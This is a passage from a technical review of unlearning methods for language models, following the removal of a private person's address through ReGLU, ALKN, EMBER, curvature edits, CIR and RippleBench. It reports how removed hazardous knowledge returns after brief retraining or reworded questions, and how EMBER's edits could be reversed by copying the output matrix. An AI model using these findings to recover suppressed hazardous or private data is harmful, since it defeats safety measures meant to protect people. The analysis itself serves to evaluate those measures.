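which lies between 0 and 2 and encourages the model to put another plausible token in first place. Xiao and colleagues compared the unlearned models with retrained ones by a statistical test and reported the logarithm of the result, where 0 is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B, ReGLU averaged −2.4 over three sizes of forget set, and the best competing low-rank method −6.9. All the models kept at least 95% of their utility. But the average hides an odd pattern, with scores of −0.7 for 1% of the authors, −5.4 for 5% and −1.1 for 10%. The middle model was still clearly distinguishable from a retrained one.

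ReGLU with a gradient-ascent loss and a retain term reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions from 64.7% to 41.8% in biosecurity and from 44.5% to 28.4% in cybersecurity. On average, it outperformed the other low-rank methods. Two years earlier, RMU had reduced the same model's biosecurity accuracy to 31.2% while preserving about 98% of its MMLU score. Xiao and colleagues compared ReGLU only with other low-rank methods, so their results don't show that it is the best choice for this task.

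### When deletion requests keep coming

A company that removes Varga's address in March may get similar requests from two of her colleagues in April. Wuerkaixi and colleagues studied such sequences and distinguished two kinds of damage. In accumulative decline, each removal reduces the model's utility somewhat, and the losses add up. In cascading degradation, one removal also weakens the model's retention of similar data that nobody has yet asked to have removed. When a request to remove that data arrives, the operator's usual treatment goes too far because the data has already been partly removed.

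Losses based on log probability make the overshoot worse, because their gradient is

∇log P = ∇P / P

and dividing by a small P can produce a very large step. The similar addresses of Varga and her colleagues are a likely case. In the experiments, the model's probability for later authors' answers fell substantially before their turn came. Removing each group from a fresh copy of the model did less harm than removing it in sequence, at a similar level of forgetting.

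The remedy that Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose, ALKN, uses a detour that avoids gradient ascent. It trains a copy of the model to know the forget set better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights:

θ_new = θ − s · (θ_trained − θ)

The number s controls the strength. Training towards known text has a lower limit on its loss, so it does not diverge. ALKN adds three safeguards. It lowers the training target for text the model has already partly forgotten, learns a mask that protects the retain set and avoids weights used for earlier requests, and trains those weights more slowly if the mask still includes them.

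In the main test, Phi-1.5 handled five requests, each covering four TOFU authors. Its utility was 0.52 at the start.

| Method | After request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| WAGLE | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Subtraction without the safeguards | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
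| ALKN | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The methods are hard to tell apart after one unlearning request. After five, a model trained with NPO has lost almost two thirds of its utility, and the fifth request alone reduced utility three times as much as the first. Most papers report tests with only a single request, which would not show this.

ALKN kept 87% of the original utility, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of more than 95%. Utility was 0.34 without the lowered training targets and 0.39 without the mask. The model trained without the lowered targets had also forgotten more than necessary, so the comparison probably exaggerates their value. Even so, stopping at the right point seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right weights.

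Longer texts were harder to unlearn. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, ALKN reduced the overlap on retained text from 0.69 to 0.46, while NPO with a retain loss reduced it to zero.

Other methods have been tested less thoroughly on sequences of requests. Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR handled successive requests about as well as single ones. Causal Routing trains separate routers for each request, and Prenkaj and colleagues leave to future research how several sets would work together. *FIT* (2026) filters out requests that duplicate earlier ones, uses an importance score to choose an unlearning method for each remaining request, and updates only the most influential layers. The filter could help in a case like Varga's, where several people might report copies of the same page, because every unnecessary round of training makes the model lose some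 of its other knowledge.

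## Erasing information from the token embeddings

The localized methods described so far mostly change the transformer blocks and leave the embedding table unchanged. After an operator switches off neurons or rewrites a feed-forward matrix, the model still starts from the same vectors for "Varga" or "Hogwarts". Read literally, "de-embedding" would mean removing information from these vectors. How useful that is depends on how much information they contain before the first block processes them.

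### What a token's vector holds

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in missing words, into 200 clusters of similar vectors. They judged that 67 of the clusters clearly grouped tokens by meaning. One contained Trump, Obama and Putin, and others contained surnames, sports teams and Halloween figures. As they point out, which names belong to politicians is arguably a fact about the world, not about language.

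This knowledge is coarse. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the vectors that Llama-2-7B assigns to historical figures' names to predict when those people died. Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gave an R² of 0.52, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average year. Vectors from a layer deep inside the model gave 0.78. Nearly all of that accuracy came from putting people in roughly the right century. Within a century, the embeddings were little help in predicting who died earlier. Simple word vectors, computed from which words occur together, did about as well as the model's embeddings. These tests show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

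Names that span several tokens are a further complication. If Varga's surname splits into "V" and "arga", no row of the embedding table stands for the whole name, and the model has to combine the pieces itself. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "Space Needle". A model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it has processed "Needle", since the next word might have been "Station". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama-2-7B reassembles words that they had split artificially, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". In the second block, attention carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece's vector.

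The token embedding table holds more information about a subject that has its own vocabulary. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors for "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort" share a direction, and editing a later layer does not change these vectors. This makes it easier to restore the erased knowledge by further training, because the model only has to relearn the steps that turn this grouping into answers. Suslik and colleagues also suspect that methods that leave the table unchanged have to make larger and more harmful changes elsewhere.

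### An early test on medical classifiers

*Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) edits the embeddings of models that assign disease categories to hospital notes. Its method, STEU, finds the tokens most strongly associated with one category and trains only their vectors and the model's final classification layer, which together make up 0.19% of the weights. F1, a measure of how well the model detects the category, fell to 0.0004. Training only the embeddings left it at 0.276, because the unchanged final layer could use the remaining signal. These models don't generate text, but the result suggests that embedding edits work best when combined with changes elsewhere in the model.

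### How EMBER edits the table

EMBER, which Suslik and colleagues developed, applies this idea to models that generate text. It changes the embedding table permanently, unlike methods that corrupt a prompt's embeddings while the model runs. The operator supplies 300 Wikipedia sentences about the target concept and 300 neutral sentences from the rest of Wikipedia. EMBER then works only with the tokens in these sentences.

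It first looks for directions that groups of tokens share. If the columns of A are the embeddings of these tokens, EMBER finds two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a direction, called a feature, and the entry Yᵢₜ gives the amount of feature i in token t. EMBER uses 100 features for Gemma-2-2B and 200 for Llama-3.1-8B. It solves for Z with Y fixed, then for Y with Z fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. After each update of Y, it keeps only the largest 1% of entries for each feature and sets the rest to zero. Without this rule, every feature could contribute a little to every token, and no feature would correspond to a particular subject.

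Next, EMBER chooses the features that represent the concept. It scores each one by

ρᵢ = (average |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in the concept sentences) / (average |Yᵢₜ| over tokens found only in the neutral sentences)

and discards those with a score of 2 or less. A language model then describes what the remaining features' tokens have in common, without knowing the target concept. In a separate step, it judges whether the description fits the concept. Suslik and colleagues separated the steps because a model that already knew the target might link a general word like "wizard" to Harry Potter. On average, 1.7 features per concept passed both filters in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.

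Finally, EMBER subtracts the chosen features:

new eₜ = eₜ − δ · (sum of Yᵢₜzᵢ over the chosen features)

Here eₜ is the token's embedding, zᵢ is the direction of feature i, and δ sets the strength of the edit. EMBER edits only tokens that occur in the concept sentences, do not occur in the neutral ones and contain a chosen feature. At most 86 tokens per concept met these conditions in Gemma, and at most 174 in Llama. Finding the features took 7 to 18 seconds, and the edit took about one second.

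### Removing one feature of three

*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) represented each word's vector as a sum of at most five directions from a shared set of about 2,000. The vectors for words with several meanings, such as "tie" and "spring", combined several of these directions.

Suppose embeddings have three entries and there are three features: z₁ = (1, 0, 0) for first names, z₂ = (0, 1, 0) for the British royal family and z₃ = (0, 1, 1) for Harry Potter. The embedding of the token "Harry" is 3z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃, or (3, 3, 2). The table shows what happens when EMBER removes z₃.

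| Token | Features | Original vector | After the edit, δ = 1 | After the edit, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry | 3z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃ | (3, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, −1, −2) |
| William | 3z₁ + 2z₂ | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Hogwarts | 4z₃ | (0, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, −4, −4) |

With δ = 1, "Harry" is still a first name with a royal association, while nothing remains of the "Hogwarts" embedding. A neuron with the key (0, 1, 1) would still respond to the edited "Harry", though with a value of 1 instead of 5, because the royal feature points partly in the same direction as the key. A δ of 1.25 would bring the response to zero.

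In real embeddings, each feature keeps 1% of the tokens, so an average token has only about one feature in Gemma and two in Llama. Much of its vector must therefore lie outside the sum of its features, in a remainder that EMBER does not change. This may be one reason larger values of δ work better. Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, and erasure improved quickly until δ reached about 50. At that strength, "Harry" would contain −98 times the Harry Potter feature. Such an edit pushes the token far in the opposite direction, which goes well beyond removing information.

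### What EMBER achieved

The tests covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, uranium and Nazism. Each concept had 50 questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Other questions covered similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels.

The original Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.4% of the questions about the target concepts correctly, and EMBER alone reduced this to 45.8%. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 92.4% to 85.4%. Suslik and colleagues also tried two cruder edits to the same tokens. Adding random noise left accuracy on the target concepts at 76.9%, and replacing each token's vector with the vocabulary average left it at 69.6%.

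They conclude that an edit has to change the right direction as well as the right tokens. However, in the second comparison, replacing a vector with the average deleted everything that set the token apart, yet the model could still answer most of the questions. EMBER reduced accuracy further, which it should not have done if it only deleted information from the same rows. Much of its effect probably comes from pushing tokens away from the concept, which disrupts the layers that still hold the knowledge.

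EMBER is mainly meant to supplement methods that change the blocks, such as RMU, described in the previous section, and CRISP. CRISP identifies internal features that are active on the concept and trains the model to suppress them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with EMBER. For the last column, the researchers trained each edited model briefly on paragraphs about the concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions.

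| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4 → 29.9 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 56 → 47 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9 → 29.2 | 70.9 → 82.0 | 55 → 42 |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8 → 22.2 | 78.0 → 81.6 | 70 → 47 |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9 → 26.9 | 76.6 → 79.2 | 76 → 52 |

The relearning results are the best evidence for editing the embedding table. RMU had already reduced Llama's accuracy to the level of guessing, so adding EMBER barely lowered it further, but EMBER prevented much of the later recovery. Llama's lowest accuracy after relearning, 35%, came from combining EMBER with SNMF. SNMF, a method by the same team, factorizes feed-forward activations in a similar way and removes the resulting directions from the weights. Most of the other combinations still recovered to well above the 25% expected from guessing, so much of the knowledge had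 survived.

The benefit was less clear when the models had to write their own answers. Adding EMBER to RMU raised Llama's accuracy on the target concepts, which should be low, from 4.2% to 8.1%, and adding it to CRISP raised accuracy from 4.8% to 10.8%. Gemma showed the same pattern. Knowledge of similar subjects survived much better with EMBER, so the tradeoff may still be worthwhile for a broad concept, but it would be a poor one for Varga because the model writes out her address.

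EMBER also needs a suitable number of features. In a smaller test with eight concepts, doubling the number for Llama from 200 to 400 erased less of the target concept, leaving accuracy on it at 54.3% instead of 28.3%. Sparse autoencoders, the more common tool for finding features, did even worse. For Harry Potter, EMBER found a group of proper names in Gemma, while an autoencoder trained on the model's activations found general themes such as magic and witchcraft.

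### Tokens that many subjects share

EMBER skips tokens that also occur in the neutral sentences, which protects common words but leaves in place any information they hold about the concept. The tokens it does edit may still have other uses. After the combined edit with SNMF, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer name the main character of Harry Potter. When the target was Valentine's Day, Llama described the scent of a rose normally, but it treated "romance" as a style of music and got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Across all the concepts, incoherent replies were most common for tokens that rarely occur outside the subject. Methods that leave the embeddings unchanged had the same problem, so editing the embeddings is not the only cause.

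Another gap is that EMBER takes its tokens from English text, so a question in another language could reach the same knowledge through unedited vectors.

EMBER also leaves the output matrix unchanged, because even small edits to it severely damaged the models' writing. In models that originally use one table for both input and output, such as Gemma, anyone with the edited weights could undo EMBER's edits by copying the output matrix over the input table. Llama-3.1-8B has separate tables, so this would not work there.

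### Secrets made of ordinary tokens

A phone number is made of tokens that also appear in other text. If a model reads digits one at a time, the endings 0142 and 0124 use the same four rows of the embedding table in a different order. No edit to those rows can remove one number and keep the other, and changing the vector for "4" would affect every price, date and address that contains it. The link between a person and a particular sequence of digits must be somewhere in the transformer blocks.

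EMBER's factorization is also unsuited to a single fact. If the 600 sentences contain 5,000 different tokens, the 1% rule gives each feature 50 of them. One person's contact details contain too few tokens to fill such a group, unlike a large fictional world. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that very narrow or rare concepts may be poor targets, and did not test private individuals.

In Varga's case, an operator could change the vector for "arga" so that the model no longer recognises her name. That would also affect prompts about anyone else called Varga, and the neurons that produce her address would remain. A prompt that described her without naming her might still activate those neurons.

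### Deleting vectors from a search index

The term "de-embedding" is ambiguous because "embedding" is also a common name for a vector used in document search. In many chatbots, a separate embedding model turns each passage in a collection of documents into a vector, and a database stores the vectors. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector and adds their text to the prompt.

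Removing a passage from this database does not make the model unlearn it, and neither does deleting it from the training data. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, explains in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that retrieval does not alter the model's trained knowledge. It adds that operators can easily update or delete entries in a vector database, unlike the information a model has learned. Conversely, if a company made its model unlearn Varga's address but left the conference page in its index, a search could put the address back into the prompt. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore uses one procedure for stored memories and their vectors and another for the model's parameters.

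Deletion from the index can be incomplete. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from a ChromaDB database, but the software only marked the vectors as deleted, and they recovered all 500 from the index.

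## Why most capabilities survive, and when they do not

A model can lose Ilse Varga's address and still write good English because the address and the grammar depend on largely different parts of the network, and because a careful method changes little else. Neither condition holds completely, so removing a fact often damages similar information too. Most papers report tests that are poor at detecting this damage.

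Some abilities also survive because unlearning fails to remove the targeted knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A method that leaves this knowledge in place is less likely to damage related knowledge.

### Few neurons matter at any one token

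A network the size of the one that memorised Varga's address can lose a few thousand random neurons with almost no effect. When Chang and colleagues switched off a random 0.5% of the neurons in every layer of Pythia-6.9B except the lowest, the share of correctly predicted tokens in memorised passages fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The choice of neurons matters far more than their number. In the programming test described earlier, models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons, presumably because almost every output depends on some of the neurons they lost.

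Most neurons contribute very little to any particular prediction. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. At every token, they zeroed the 92.2% most weakly activated neurons in the chosen experts, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

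This means that a neuron matters mainly where it activates strongly. It does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the zeroed set changes from token to token, and a neuron that barely activates in a sentence about hydrology may be essential in one about tennis. If the neurons behind Varga's address barely activate on most other text, an operator can disable them with almost no effect on how the model handles that text.

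The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, close in size to Varga's, needed about 105,000. An ordinary sentence therefore uses many neurons, and an edit will probably disable some of them.

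### How specialised neurons are

Localized removal would be easy if each neuron had one narrow function. For years, interpretability researchers mostly believed that neurons don't work this way, because many respond to inputs that seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had "one main job", about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

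As Cammarata acknowledges, these percentages depend on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation must be to be left out of the audit. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. But they could use a short written description of a neuron to predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a given passage or in random text, which would be difficult if most neurons were arbitrary mixtures.

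Other recent work supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the running sum instead of only what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

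Disabling a neuron that has a single, simple function can still affect unrelated knowledge. In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An operator who disabled it to remove knowledge of hacking tools might also weaken the model's answers about the Bible.

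Chang and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in a test on naturally memorised passages. They switched off the neurons that a method attributed to the target passage. The table gives the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of tokens that Pythia-6.9B predicted correctly.

| Method | Neurons switched off | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
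| Learned gates | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.1% | −16.9 | −2.3 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With learned gates, disabling five times as many neurons doubled the loss on the target but almost quadrupled the loss on the other passages. The figure for the other passages is an average over about 500, most of them unrelated to the target, but in GPT-2 XL the damage was concentrated among similar texts. Disabling the neurons for one mailing address caused substantial losses on other mailing addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect quotations from several of these sources, which may be why the model stores them together.

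The method in their experiment may have failed to find the neurons specific to each passage, or no such neurons may exist. Shone and Dunlap's results favour the second explanation. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If so, Varga's address would depend on a combination of neurons for concepts such as academic email addresses, Hungarian surnames and the conference. Each neuron could have one main function in Cammarata's sense and still help the model recall the details of hundreds of other people.

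This specialisation explains why removing Varga's address does not affect the model's French grammar or its knowledge of chess openings. It does much less to preserve the model's knowledge of Varga's colleagues' addresses.

### Memorised text and the curvature of the loss

Other research separates memorised text from general ability without looking for particular neurons. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proposals that some of a network's parameters capture patterns that generalise, while others mainly memorise unusual examples. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a division in directions through the weights.

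Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, it is high in some directions because a small change can spoil an exact recitation. Averaged over many texts, however, those directions have lower curvature than directions that many texts share. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a memorised passage and zero for the other 9,999 passages in a sample, which gives an average of 0.01. A direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every passage, and so an average of 1. Text that the model has memorised word for word is therefore likely to be stored in directions with low average curvature.

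Computing the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations a that entered the matrix and the gradients g at its output. They then found the eigenvectors vⱼ of the average of aaᵀ, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of the average of ggᵀ, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each pair gives one component of the matrix:

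component (i, j) = (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) · uᵢvⱼᵀ, with approximate curvature λᵢμⱼ

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 60% of the total, and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The edit needs no forget set, although they used known memorised passages to choose the layers.

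The comparison method trains a mask that switches off individual weights, using a forget set and a retain set. The table shows the percentage of passages recited exactly or questions answered correctly.

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | Trained mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web passages, not used to train the mask | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorised historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
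| Logic and other reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Facts, with a source text to consult (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |

The curvature edit had little effect on logical reasoning or on answering questions with a source text. It made the model worse at answering from memory and worst of all at arithmetic. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may need precise directions that few other tasks use, but their results do not settle which explanation is right.

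Rare facts were the most fragile. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to its original level on companies' chief executives. A private person's email address is rarer still, so this edit might well remove it, along with many other obscure facts that nobody asked the operator to remove. The trained mask did much less harm to facts and arithmetic but left more than half of the quotations in place, because it had learned to suppress only text similar to its forget set.

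There is also a limit in principle to how cleanly memorisation can be separated from language ability. According to earlier research summarised in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), certain tokens in a prompt trigger parts of a memorised paragraph, and the model fills the gaps with its ordinary knowledge of language. No edit could remove everything the model uses in this kind of recall without damaging its language ability. The curvature edit and the mask both did some harm, raising perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8 and 23.6 respectively.

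### Protecting what the model should keep

Most training methods rely on a retain term to limit damage, but it can only protect what the retain set represents, and it can also counteract the unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports this conflict in gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term, and in Circuit Breakers, which pushes internal vectors away from their original directions. Small changes in the settings shifted the balance between forgetting and retaining. In one Circuit Breakers run, the retain term suddenly undid most of the earlier unlearning.

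Sondej and Yang trace the conflict to representations that the two sets share. A training step can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by weakening the link between France and Paris, but it can also weaken the model's representation of a capital, or its tendency to give an answer after "is". In Llama-3.2-1B, they compared the weight changes that different facts would cause. The changes for France's capital and for "The capital of Spain is Madrid" had a cosine similarity of 0.84. By the damage formula in the section on further training, each unit of forgetting about France would cause about 0.84 units of damage to the Spain fact, if the two gradients were equally long. More distant facts, such as what salt contains, had a similarity of around 0.1 to the France change.

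AlphaEdit avoids some of this damage by keeping its change out of directions that a retained sample uses. CIR works without such a sample by removing from the weight update whatever many texts have in common, on the assumption that this is irrelevant to the fact being removed.

The reason this works can be seen in a single training step, which changes a weight matrix by

ΔW = −η g aᵀ

where a is the activation vector that enters the matrix, g is the gradient at its output and η is the step size. For a different prompt, with activation a′, the output then changes by

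ΔW a′ = −η (a · a′) g

The side effect therefore depends on the overlap a · a′. Suppose activations have three entries, one for "an email address comes next", one for Varga and one for her colleague. Varga's prompt gives (4, 1, 0) and her colleague's gives (4, 0, 1). Varga's vector has an overlap of 17 with itself and 16 with her colleague's, so a step meant for Varga moves her colleague's output 94% as far as hers. If CIR removes the first entry from the vector used in the update, that vector becomes (0, 1, 0), which has an overlap of 1 with Varga's original vector and 0 with her colleague's. The operator then needs a step 17 times as large to move Varga's output as far as before, but the step no longer changes her colleague's output.

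Real activations do not have one entry per concept, so CIR finds the common directions by principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It first removes the mean direction m, scaled to length 1, and then the leading components pᵢ:

ã = a − (a · m)m

a_pure = ã − Σᵢ (ã · pᵢ)pᵢ

Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, recomputing them after each pass through the forget set. Any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well. They combined this with a loss that reduces the overlap between each feed-forward layer's output and its original output.

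Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, stopping as soon as the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, the two rival methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous facts by at most one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for those methods to 3%. They then trained every model on related facts and measured how much of the drop in accuracy lasted. The lasting drop from CIR was 80 times that of the best rival in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity.

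The multiples are large mainly because the rivals' lasting reductions were small. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so a factor of 80 means the best rival's lasting reduction in biology was below one point. With CIR and no retain training, accuracy after the further training was still 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, although some questions are easy to guess.

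In 50 unlearning runs with different settings, the further training restored only the knowledge removed after a model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang infer that collateral damage makes unlearning easier to reverse, because training on related text repairs the shared representations and thereby restores the unwanted knowledge. If they are right, preserving a model's other abilities conflicts less with permanently removing a fact than is usually assumed.

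CIR would need to be adapted to remove facts about a single person. Sondej and Yang had the best results when they computed the common directions from the forget set itself, which covered well over a hundred facts. If the forget set were only about Varga, her name would be in every sentence, so CIR would treat it as common and leave it out of the update. An operator could avoid this by computing the components from sentences about many people's contact details. Forget-set sentences that were short and contained little besides the unwanted fact caused much less damage than longer ones.

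### Knowledge close to the target

Damage often follows similarity of subject as well as similarity of form. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how it changes with distance from the removed subject. If U is a model's accuracy on a concept, θ the original model and θ′ the edited one, the ripple effect at distance x is

R(x) = average of [U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)] over all concepts c′ at distance x from the target

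They took 584 topics from the hazardous-biology questions in WMDP and retrieved up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each. They then had a language model write 352,961 multiple-choice questions about the articles. The measure of distance is rough. For example, the articles ranked closest to "Agent Orange" include an album of that name and the colour orange.

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy most near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance from the target increased. With gradient difference and TAR, it stayed well below the original level at every distance. Each method produced nearly the same curve in three other models, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. Earlier evaluations of the same edited models had found only minimal losses on MMLU.

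The edited models also did far worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. A method can therefore damage knowledge of related harmless topics while leaving much of the target subject accessible through differently worded questions.

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish between unavoidable and incidental damage from removal. Some damage is unavoidable because a model may be able to rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces, so a complete removal would have to remove those pieces too. Dual-use subjects present this problem. For example, the articles closest to "horizontal gene transfer", one of the WMDP topics, include those on plasmids and bacterial conjugation, which both belong in any introductory biology course. Incidental damage arises when two things merely appear together in the training text, as the names of two researchers might. The people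 listed on Varga's conference page are an example.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in the model's internal vectors. The closer a retained example's vectors were to those of the forget set, the more the model's answer to it changed after unlearning. The paper proposes sampling these nearby examples more often when training on the retain set.

This remedy can undo some of the unlearning. In the tests of RMU, retain data close to the hazardous subjects tended to restore the removed knowledge. The same could happen with Varga's address. Her colleagues' addresses probably follow the same pattern as hers, with a first name, a surname and the conference's domain. The better the model learns that pattern from the retain set, the more easily it could reconstruct her address from her name.

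### What an average score can hide

An average score can hide damage like this. After the curvature edit, for example, OLMo-2 7B's average on BIG-Bench Hard, which weights its 27 tasks equally, fell by only 2.4 points.

| Tasks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | −22.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | −17.6 |
| Average of the other 25 tasks | 50.2 | 49.2 | −1.0 |
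| Average of all 27 tasks | 49.9 | 47.5 | −2.4 |

The model lost more than a third of its accuracy at counting objects and 60% of its accuracy at multistep arithmetic. These two tasks account for about three fifths of the total decline. But a fall of 22.8 points in one of the 27 tasks lowers the average by only 0.8 points. Gains on other tasks, such as a 4.8-point rise on Boolean expressions, also offset some of the losses in the average.

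The more subjects a test covers, the less each one affects the average score. If a test has 50 equally weighted subjects and a model falls from 60% to the guessing level of 25% in one of them, its average drops by 0.7 points. Similarly, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell by 1.0 point after RMU, which hid its loss of introductory virology.

Two methods can also lower an average by similar amounts while harming different tasks. The trained mask lowered the BIG-Bench Hard average by 3.6 points, slightly more than the curvature edit did. With the mask, the model's score on sorting words alphabetically fell from 13.6% to 0.4% and its score on sports questions fell by 17.6 points, while multistep arithmetic fell by only 2 points. The curvature edit left word sorting unchanged.

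Multiple-choice questions may miss further damage, because a model can recognise a correct answer that it can no longer explain. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore uses open-ended questions, which a language model writes from keywords in the forget set. If an example in the forget set describes mixing two chemicals into a bomb, the questions might cover mixing ingredients in a kitchen or the harmless uses of either chemical. *PreUnlearn* (2026) similarly gives separate scores for the forget set and for passages close to it in meaning.

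MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard include no questions about the email addresses of people at Varga's conference, so a model could lose all of those addresses without any change in its scores. A useful test would start with the other addresses on the same page, then move to researchers' addresses at other institutions, other people called Varga, and finally hydrology, with a separate score for each group.

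## Whether the information has gone from the weights

After unlearning, the model may no longer give Ilse Varga's address when someone types the start of the sentence from the conference page. The address may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there while some other change keeps it out of the output. Someone who only reads the model's replies can't tell which has happened. The difference matters because a suppressed address may return when somebody words the question differently or trains the model further for an unrelated purpose.

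### Removal and suppression

Suppose the model's score for Varga's address is the sum of two neurons' contributions, 5 from the first and 0 from the second. An operator can bring the score to zero by changing the first neuron's contribution to 0 or the second's to −5. In the second case, the first neuron still adds 5, so the address comes back if a rephrased question activates only that neuron, or if later training moves the second neuron's contribution back towards zero.

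Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal formally. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the answer when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

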